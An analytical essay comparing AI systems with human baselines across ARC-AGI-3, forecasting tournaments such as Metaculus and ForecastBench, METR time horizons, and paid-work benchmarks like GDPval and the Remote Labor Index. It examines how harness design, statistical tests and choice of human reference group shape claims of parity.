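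ARC-AGI-3 launched with scores of 100% for humans and under 1% for AI. A critic in *momom2's shortform* calls this contrast "basically p-hacking", which usually means analyzing data in many ways until one gives the desired result. The accusation goes too far, because ARC Prize stated its selection rule and published the replays that let others check its claim. But the critic is right that the 100% reflects the benchmark's design more than typical human performance.

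OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the public replays that an average person would score 48% under the same formula. OpenAI benefits from a lower human score, but its estimate is consistent with the completion rates. Players who fail a game still get credit for the levels they completed, and players who finish slowly lose some credit.

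People could probably do better than 48% under other conditions. The typical failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although participants could play for at least 20. They received a fee of about $130 plus $5 for each completed game, so they had reason to leave a hard game and try another. A larger bonus for finishing every game might have raised the completion rate considerably.

Even for a single level, the human baseline counts only the players who completed it. Two of twelve players reached and finished the last level of sp80, and the "median human" for that level is the slower of the two. If ARC Prize had ranked all twelve, with the ten who didn't finish at the bottom, the median player would have been one of those ten.

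At launch in March, the best AI score was 0.5%, far below both the average tester's score and the official standard. The choice of reference group began to matter once AI scores were between 48% and 100%.

### From under 1% to 100%

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A much simpler program had won a contest in summer 2025 by scoring 12.58% on three hidden games from an early version of the benchmark. It learned which actions were likely to change the picture and then tried many of them. The March test used different games, but the result suggests that the large models were getting little from their general abilities.

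GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% on July 9, and ARC Prize lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.2% two weeks later. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed on September 2. The table shows the best results with two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it writes for itself, and the provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
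|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median finisher on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could complete the games, because AI would need to explore more. Instead, once a leading model had worked out the rules of a game, it usually played about as efficiently as people or better.

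Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It turned each game into a compact set of rules and coordinates, written in a shorthand it invented as it played. For example, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" meant that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

The gap has closed only for some models. In October, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 5.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so a good score on the puzzles evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on the games. Grok 4.7 scored 10.1% on the games in September.

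Measured by actions, Astra learns more efficiently than the people tested, but it costs about 27 times as much per attempt. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid human participants about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. The foundation acknowledges that an efficient learner would also save time, computing power and data, but it chose to count only actions.

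Cheaper systems are catching up. The foundation released the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. Entries had to run offline on limited hardware, and the winners had to publish their methods. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25%, while the previous year's winner scored 24.03%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed its $700,000 grand prize.

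*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which used a compressed version of a freely available Chinese language model and had nine hours on a single graphics processor to play the ARC-AGI-3 games. Its agents tested guesses about the rules with short runs of moves, then saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard, which shows that playing these games well no longer requires a data center. But contest entries like this one are built for the benchmark, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than those of general-purpose models.

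### The dispute over memory

Changing the harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than changing its reasoning effort. Across six reasoning-effort settings, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the adapter. The harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by about 11 points with the standard harness but trails it by about 2 with the adapter.

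ARC Prize had studied 160 game runs by two earlier models and traced their failures to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, after looking at runs by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI blamed much of the confusion on the harness. After every move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model could see its past moves but not the plan behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 40 pictures, and some levels take people about 50 actions.

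OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with compaction, which summarizes the earlier part of a long session. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that it trains its models with these settings and its customers use them, so a test without them measures a product that nobody uses.

The foundation argues for a common harness so that every model gets the same instructions and memory, and a difference in score reflects the models. Without such a rule, it argues, engineers can put their own intelligence into the harness. The foundation saw this happen when outside researchers built a harness around a few public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on the game tr87, but on bp35, which its builders had not seen, the model scored 0% with or without it.

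A later harness raised scores even more. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness. When a model scored below 80 on a game, the researchers reran the game with more reasoning effort and kept the better result, whereas ARC Prize gave each person a single attempt.

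Chollet eventually said that harnesses designed for the benchmark are unacceptable but general-purpose settings available to every customer are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now publishes separate scores for the standard harness and the provider adapter, but it still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

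That may be a reasonable demand of an AGI, but the human participants didn't face it. A person playing tu93 remembers suspecting that a patrol would turn left, and why. A model on the standard harness retains such a guess only if it wrote it down. To put people in the same position, researchers would need a relay in which a new person makes each move after reading the previous player's notes. Nobody has tested people this way, so the standard harness has no matching human baseline.

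The adapter is the fairer condition for comparing models with people, because remembering one's own reasoning is a normal part of playing a game, and the adapter restores that memory without adding any knowledge of the games. The comparison is still imperfect, since the participants had no scratch pad, while a model can consult an exact record of recent moves that few people could memorize. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a setup that let it write and run code, and in tu93 it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols. That result should be compared with the performance of a person who has a computer and can program.

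How much the dispute matters depends on the human standard. If the standard is 100%, Astra met it only with the adapter. If it is the average tester, Astra was ahead even without its reasoning. It scored 62.7% on the harder private games, while OpenAI estimates that people score 48% on the public ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was still below that estimate even with OpenAI's preferred settings.

### Plans for a fourth version

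ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that it is AGI. The games have fixed rules, a fixed goal and only a few possible actions, unlike most situations outside a test. Chollet has proposed that AI will have reached general intelligence when nobody can make tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. The foundation is still looking for such tasks.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas instead of applying known ones. Choosing a human baseline for these tasks may be harder than it was for the games, because most people can learn a simple game in ten minutes but far fewer can produce a new idea on request. If ordinary people also struggle with the tasks, the foundation will have to compare AI with unusually inventive people or accept that ARC-AGI-4 no longer tests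 what people find easy.

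## Forecasting tournaments: how to tell a tie from a defeat

Forecasting tournaments largely avoid contamination. Nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their predictions, so the answers can't be in a model's training data. People can also forecast the same events in the same week as the AI, so the human baseline can be as recent as the AI's score.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing people in this way in the 1980s. He collected checkable predictions from political and economic experts and waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people with real skill and called them superforecasters. They and the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, are now the main groups that AI is compared with.

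Forecasters cannot have memorized the answers to questions about the future, but they can do well by repeating other people's forecasts, or the price on a betting market, if they can see them. Metaculus therefore hides its professionals' forecasts from the AI systems that compete against them.

### Scoring a match between two forecasts

Metaculus has compared professional forecasters with bots since 2024. A bot is usually a language model set up to search the news before answering. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the tournament of early 2026, in which 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before March 15. Ten professionals, chosen for their forecasting records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss each other's forecasts, while the bots had the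 last hour and a half of that period.

To compare teams, Metaculus combines each side's forecasts, using the median probability for yes-or-no questions. The ten bots on the AI team qualified through their results on questions that the professionals never received, so luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The head-to-head score for each question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professional team's probability),

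where both probabilities are the ones given to the outcome that occurred. A negative score favors the people.

Suppose the bots give an event a 70% chance and the professionals give it 80%. If it happens, the bots' score relative to the professionals is 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13.4. If it doesn't happen, the score is 100 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about +40.5, because the bots gave that outcome 30% and the professionals gave it 20%. We need many such questions to tell whose probabilities were better. If events like this happen 80% of the time, the bots average −2.6 per question. If they happen 70% of the time, the bots average +2.8, even though the professionals score better on 70% of the questions.

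In spring 2026, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were larger, and the average was only −1.25. Counting questions won would have given the professionals a clear victory, because two sides with equal chances on each question would produce such a lopsided count only about 1% of the time. The average is the better measure because counting wins rewards a forecaster for being slightly more confident than the opponent about likely outcomes, whether or not that confidence is justified.

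### Six seasons of results

The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated as explained below.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
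| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

If the professionals assigned a probability of 80% to every outcome that occurred, the bots would score −20.03 by assigning about 65% to those outcomes, and −0.26 by assigning 79.8%.

The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026, since the intervals for those two seasons don't overlap. The earlier ups and downs may be chance. Metaculus points out that the bots' true level could have been −15 throughout the first four seasons. The small gain from spring to summer 2026 could easily be chance too (p = 0.784).

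### What a p-value of 0.935 leaves open

For the summer gap of 0.26 points, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935. This means that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would appear 93.5% of the time. It does not mean that the teams are 93.5% likely to be equal.

The p-value can be used to work out how precise the result is. A two-sided p-value of 0.935 corresponds to a gap of about 0.082 standard errors, where the standard error measures how much the average would vary from one set of questions to another. The standard error is therefore 0.26/0.082, or about 3.2 points, and the 95% confidence interval is

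−0.26 ± 1.98 × 3.2 ≈ −0.26 ± 6.3.

The data are consistent with anything from a lead of about 6 points for the bots to a lead of about 6.5 points for the professionals. If the professionals gave an event an 80% chance and it happened, the bots would have given it about 85% at the first extreme and about 75% at the second.

By the same method, the spring standard error was about 1.8. The summer gap was closer to zero, but the spring tournament was better evidence that the teams were close, because it made a human lead of more than 5 points implausible and the summer tournament did not.

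A finding of "no significant difference" in a forecasting tournament, as in a six-game chess match, is weak evidence that the two sides are equal, because the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect a difference. In the fourth quarter of 2024, the professionals led the bots by 8.9 points, which was not statistically significant, but their leads in the seasons before and after were. The bots probably did not draw level for three months and then fall behind again. If the professionals really were 5 points better, a tournament as imprecise as the one in summer 2026 would find a significant difference only about a third of the time.

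An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before the tournament, the organizers choose a margin, the largest gap they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests on the results, one to rule out a human lead of at least that size and one to rule out a bot lead of at least that size. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the teams are equivalent within the margin. In practice, the organizers check whether the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely inside the margin.

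| Margin chosen beforehand | Spring 2026 (−4.3 to 1.8) | Summer 2026 (−5.6 to 5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points either way | Not shown | Not shown |
| 5 points either way | Equivalent | Not shown |
| 6 points either way | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The organizers must fix the margin in advance, because anyone who has seen the results can pick one that gives the answer they prefer. The differences between professionals can help them choose its size. In spring, the best and worst of the ten professionals averaged 25.3 and 18.6 on a closely related score that compares each forecaster with all the others. A margin of 3 points would be less than half of that gap, which seems strict but reasonable.

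Passing such a test would take a larger tournament. If the teams were truly equal, the organizers would need a standard error of about 1 point to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points. That would require roughly three times as many questions as in spring, or ten times as many if results varied as much as they did in summer.

### Teams and individuals

Wilson also ranked the professionals and bots individually for summer 2026. Four of the ten professionals finished ahead of every bot. Professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

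Better individuals don't always make a better team, because combining forecasts cancels out only the errors that members don't share. Suppose each member's error has variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The average of ten forecasts then has error variance

v × (r + (1 − r)/10).

In an invented example, each professional has an error variance (v) of 1.0, and the correlation between the professionals' errors (r) is 0.9. For the bots, v is 1.6 and r is 0.5. Each bot is much less accurate than each professional, but the professionals' combined error variance is 0.91 and the bots' is 0.88, so the bot team is slightly better.

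The real correlations may be quite different, but the professionals' errors were probably similar, because they could read one another's forecasts. Each person in the individual ranking therefore had help from nine skilled colleagues, while each bot worked without seeing anyone else's answer, though some bots combine several models internally. The team match is the fairer comparison because both sides benefit from combining forecasts.

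The bots' score also depends on which bots are in the team. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But adding weaker bots makes a team worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, a human lead about as large as those in 2024.

The ranking is less firm than the team result. It uses total scores, so a bot that misses questions ranks lower. In spring, one bot came fifteenth after answering 71 of the 99 questions, although its average score was the fifth highest. It may have missed the other questions through bad luck, or its average may be high because it was lucky in the ones it answered. The top professional's average was also less than 5 points above the top-ranked bot's, and their confidence intervals overlapped widely.

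### The Cup that AI won

The Metaculus Cup is the most popular tournament for people on Metaculus, which says bots may enter but can't win prizes. In summer 2025, Mantic's system came eighth of 549, the first time a bot had reached the top ten. Another company's system came third in spring 2026. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places. AFP noted the following month, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, that no AI had won the Cup before.

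Beating hundreds of entrants is less impressive than it sounds, because most of them answer few questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. *AI forecasting in 2026* also compares it with the 54 entrants who forecast more than three-quarters of the questions, and it ranked 33rd among them too, which put it in the bottom half.

In *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2025), Wilson, who runs Metaculus's comparisons, warns that a Cup has only about 60 questions and that most entrants are amateurs. With so few questions, the order at the top can change quickly. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading on August 20 with 661 points, followed by two people with 621 and 588. By the end, another AI system had passed both people.

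Bots are also more likely to take the top places by chance when more of them enter. Suppose 50 equally good forecasters compete seriously. If 10 of them are bots, bots will take the top two places about 4% of the time. If 20 are bots, that rises to about 16%. A report that bots took the top two places should therefore include how many entered.

De Neufville, who works with one of the competing companies, says the Cups are more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests. That seems right. Still, AI held five of the top ten places in August, which would be very unlikely if the best bots were far behind the people who enter. The Cup shows that the best bots belong near the top of that field, but it can't show that they are better than Metaculus's professionals.

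### Parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, produces a separate benchmark called ForecastBench. Half of its questions come from data series such as stock prices, and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Its index is (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the average squared difference between the forecasts and what happened, adjusted for how difficult the questions were. Before that adjustment, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. Harford gives September 2026 scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI system and 62.8 for ordinary people, all of which are closer to 50 than to 100.

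In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, with p-values of 0.41 for a system from Cassi AI and 0.14 to 0.16 for others from xAI and Google DeepMind. Again, this is a failure to find a difference, not a test of equivalence. By this standard, AI can reach parity more easily when there are fewer human forecasts. The institute acknowledges that the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

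The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts on a single day in July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. Those 57 count for half of the superforecasters' overall score. The AI systems answered later questions. The institute adjusts for differences in difficulty, but says this correction becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in fall 2026.

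Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have shown that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasting, but this is a fair point about the reference group. But the human score comes from the median of all 39 forecasts, so it has some of the advantage of a team without the discussion. Good Judgment also noted that Metaculus's professionals had always beaten AI by a large margin. That was reasonable given the results through mid-2025, but Metaculus published the much closer spring result a few weeks later.

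Scores on market questions are also harder to interpret because both people and AI could see, and copy, the market price from ten days before the forecasts were due. Dominus calculates that submitting this price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on those questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi AI's system. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. The comparison between people and AI is still fair in this respect, since both had the price, but a high score on these questions is partly due to the market price.

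### Why the results don't contradict each other

Each result compares different people with different AI systems.

| Comparison | People | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, September 2026 | Anyone who entered | Any bot that entered | AI first and second |
| Team match, summer 2026 | Ten professionals combined | Ten best bots combined | People ahead by 0.26, not significant |
| Individual ranking, summer 2026 | Ten professionals separately | Every bot separately | People in the top four places |
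| ForecastBench, September 2026 | Median of 39 superforecasters in 2024 | Best AI system | 68.9 to 68.8 |

These findings could all be true if the professionals were individually slightly better than the best bots. The professionals would then usually lead an individual ranking. A bot could still win a Cup, because several strong bots compete against a mostly amateur field, and one or two of those bots are likely to have a good run over 60 questions. In the team match, combining forecasts would help the bots more than the professionals, whose forecasts were already similar, so the gap could disappear.

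The team match deserves the most weight in deciding whether to replace a forecasting team with bots, because both sides answered the same questions at the same time. It supports the claim that the best bots, combined, are now close to a team of professionals. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) makes a slightly stronger claim, that AI equals or beats top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. That may be true, but the Metaculus results don't establish it.

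"Traditional" forecasting excludes a lot, including conditional questions, such as how one party's victory in an election would change the chance of a stock market crash. Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on these questions in a test about a year earlier, and that researchers in the field thought it still trailed the top superforecasters. To test forecasts about causes, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with a single change.

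Both sides have found AI progress hard to predict. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. If both teams in a match had said 5%, their head-to-head score on that question would have been zero, the same as if both had said 95%.

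## Time horizons and paid work: measuring AI against human hours

An employer can learn little from an exam score or a forecasting score about which work a model could take over. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, reports results in a more familiar unit, the hours a skilled person would need. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in those hours, that it completes with a 50% success rate. The human times are used to rank tasks by difficulty, with longer tasks counted as harder, rather than as a score for the model to beat.

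### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can.

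METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the task's human time is (1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3), or 2 hours. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people t hours, α depends on the model's ability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is zero when p is 50%, so the time horizon is h = 2^(α/β). If β is about 0.69, the formula simplifies to

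p = 1 / (1 + t/h).

The table applies this simpler curve to a model with a horizon of 27 hours.

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% |
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6.75 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 81 hours | 25% |

A user who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time can rely on it only for tasks that take a human less than about 7 hours. For 99% success, the limit would be 16 minutes. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

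The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can run. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task, because each repair reveals the next problem.

### From under an hour to 27 hours

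Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and other METR researchers introduced the time-horizon measure in March 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes and the longest horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which means horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the older rate.

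Going from one hour to 27 in twenty months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check, but it too shows growth well above the old rate. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis of METR's data, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the assumptions, but the horizons changed much more. METR leaves out failed human attempts, and accounting for them raised horizons by 28–47%, because a task that some people fail probably takes longer than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the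 typical difference between one person and another would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same applied to the newer tasks, a horizon measured at 27 hours could really be 12 or 62 hours.

Such an error barely affects the doubling time because it moves every model's horizon by the same factor. It would matter if the error grew with task length, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

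In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found a different problem with METR's formula, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. In their reanalysis of the 228 tasks and 26 models, tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one without improving much, but had to improve a lot to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the assumption held fairly well, but nobody can know in advance whether it will hold for tasks longer than the longest in the data, about 30 hours.

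### Why long tasks are so hard to measure

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, testers need both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this set of tasks.

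Adding longer tasks is expensive. METR has typically had about four people attempt each task. For a 27-hour task, that means 108 hours of skilled work, or $10,800 at an assumed rate of $100 an hour. Fifty such tasks would cost $540,000, not including the cost of writing them or replacing people who gave up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and testers lengthen tasks to match, the cost of timing people on each task doubles at the same rate.

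The alternative is to ask an expert how long a task would take. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR already did this for 29% of the 228 tasks, because it could not get valid times or too few people succeeded. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, says the November update added tasks "estimated" to take people far longer than the old ones. Estimates save money, but a horizon that depends on them is no longer a comparison between the model and people who did the work.

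Scoring is also difficult. A program can check whether code runs, but judging whether a research plan is good takes an expert's time, and another expert might disagree. So when METR had models design new tests of AI, its own researchers graded them. None of the tests was considered useful, although Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had risen to "borderline above the bar" from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

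### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 used paid work directly and gave very different impressions of AI.

OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied their finished work. A typical task took them about seven hours. Other professionals in the same occupation then judged whether the AI's version was better than, worse than or as good as the person's, without knowing which was which.

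Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1, the best model when the benchmark launched, as better than or equal to industry experts in just under half of the comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% in December 2025. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) treated that as parity with the experts and judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was probably better still. Because ties count in the AI's favor, a model that only matches the experts can score above 50%. If graders called a fifth of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, each side would score 60%.

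Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, which had built Humanity's Last Exam, released the Remote Labor Index a month after GDPval. It has 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Evaluators compared the AI's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The best system, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work on six of the projects (2.5%).

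| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly documents, spreadsheets and slides | Whole freelance projects, many with video, audio or 3D models |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Question for the graders | Which version is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Best AI at launch | Just under 50% better or equal | 2.5% accepted |

The length of the projects explains some of the gap. If a project has ten parts and the client needs all of them, a system that gets each part right 90% of the time, independently of the others, finishes 35% of projects. One that gets each right 69% of the time finishes about 2.5%. The kind of work mattered too, because language models are best with text and were worst at the visual skills needed for an animated video or a set of floor plans. Many of the failures were basic, such as corrupt files and missing pieces.

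Neither benchmark measured how people would have done under the same conditions. The freelancers' acceptance rate was 100% because their own work became the standard, much as First Proof's contributors scored ten out of ten. GDPval had one professional's answer for each task, so parity means matching one specialist per task, not a team or the best in the field.

The 2.5% score is also more than a year old. At the rate METR reports for software, horizons would have grown about tenfold since then, so the launch score is a poor guide to current systems. The contrast in design has held up better. An AI can win most comparisons of seven-hour documents and still be unable to deliver a finished project, so either result alone would have misled readers about how ready AI was to do paid work.

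### Twelve accountants

Mercor, a company that recruits experts and sells evaluation data to AI developers, gave people the same tasks as models. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, who averaged about five and a half years of experience. Each received four scenarios about closing a company's books at the end of the month. They had to search the company's files for the right numbers, do the calculations and deliver a table of results.

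The accountants averaged about 37%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 attempts. The model finished each attempt in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Each scoring criterion met cost $0.21 with the model and $10.35 with the accountants. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI help improves accountants' work, but the models' scores left no room for improvement.

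OpenAI's o3 passed the accountants' average in spring 2025, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Some cheaper models were still below the average in October 2026.

Twelve people are enough to establish a gap of 63 points, just as nine were enough on SimpleBench when models were far behind. The licensed accountants scored so low partly because the tasks included requirements that were realistic but easy to miss, a result of Mercor having originally built them to make models fail. The mistakes also compounded. If five totals in the final table depend on one number that an accountant overlooks, all five are wrong, even if the rest of the work is faultless.

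The task writers had expected about 30% from a junior accountant and 55% from a mid-level one, so the 37% result did not surprise them. In an office, a colleague might have caught the missing number, and the accountant would have known the company's files from the month before. The study compares unreviewed work by newcomers with unreviewed work by AI, and the AI's lead in that comparison is very large.

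Barton also concludes that the best benchmarks will increasingly measure work no single person could do. Some of Mercor's tasks already take several experts tens of hours to build. Barton may well be right, but Mercor's business is supplying such tasks, so it would profit from the shift. Those benchmarks would also have no human baseline.

### The same hours in a real workplace

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for March and October. The last column shows what the simple curve would predict for a model with a 27-hour horizon.

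| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 | Curve with a 27-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | About 91% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | About 83% |

Applying the same curve in reverse to the October rates gives a horizon of roughly two and a half to three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. Success also varied with the type of work. The agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

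Part of the gap comes from definitions. OpenAI counts any human intervention against the agent in its figures. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas a company's own staff know its code. METR warns that its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what an experienced colleague could.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart misleads people about real work, using OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and similar data from Google. One extrapolation of METR's trend put the 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which makes their internal 80% horizons about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, respectively.

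The 26.7-hour figure is an extrapolation from a separate index of AI capabilities, not a METR measurement. The worked example's 80% horizon of just under 7 hours would give a ratio to OpenAI's figure of about 34. That is still very large, and Naam is right that "27 hours" does not describe what an agent can do unattended in an office.

His second claim, that the gap is growing, is less secure. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. But the simple curve puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March, and it had roughly tripled by October. That is a doubling every four to five months, close to METR's rate. Both findings can be true if agents improved mostly on harder tasks but kept failing some short ones for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing permissions or unclear requests.

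### From tasks to jobs

Even a model that succeeded at every task on METR's list might not be able to do a software engineer's job, because the tasks, like AtCoder's contest problems, specify exactly what to produce. *AppSci-Bench* tests whether models can work this out by questioning a simulated client, who gives a vague description and reveals the details only when asked. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, drew out only 65% of the requirements. Models also had to write their own tests to check their work. They reached a near-perfect score on these tests in 65% of cases, but the best system scored only 59.1% on the hidden tests.

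Most jobs also lack an automatic scorer. METR found that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running a program to check it. Code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to accept.

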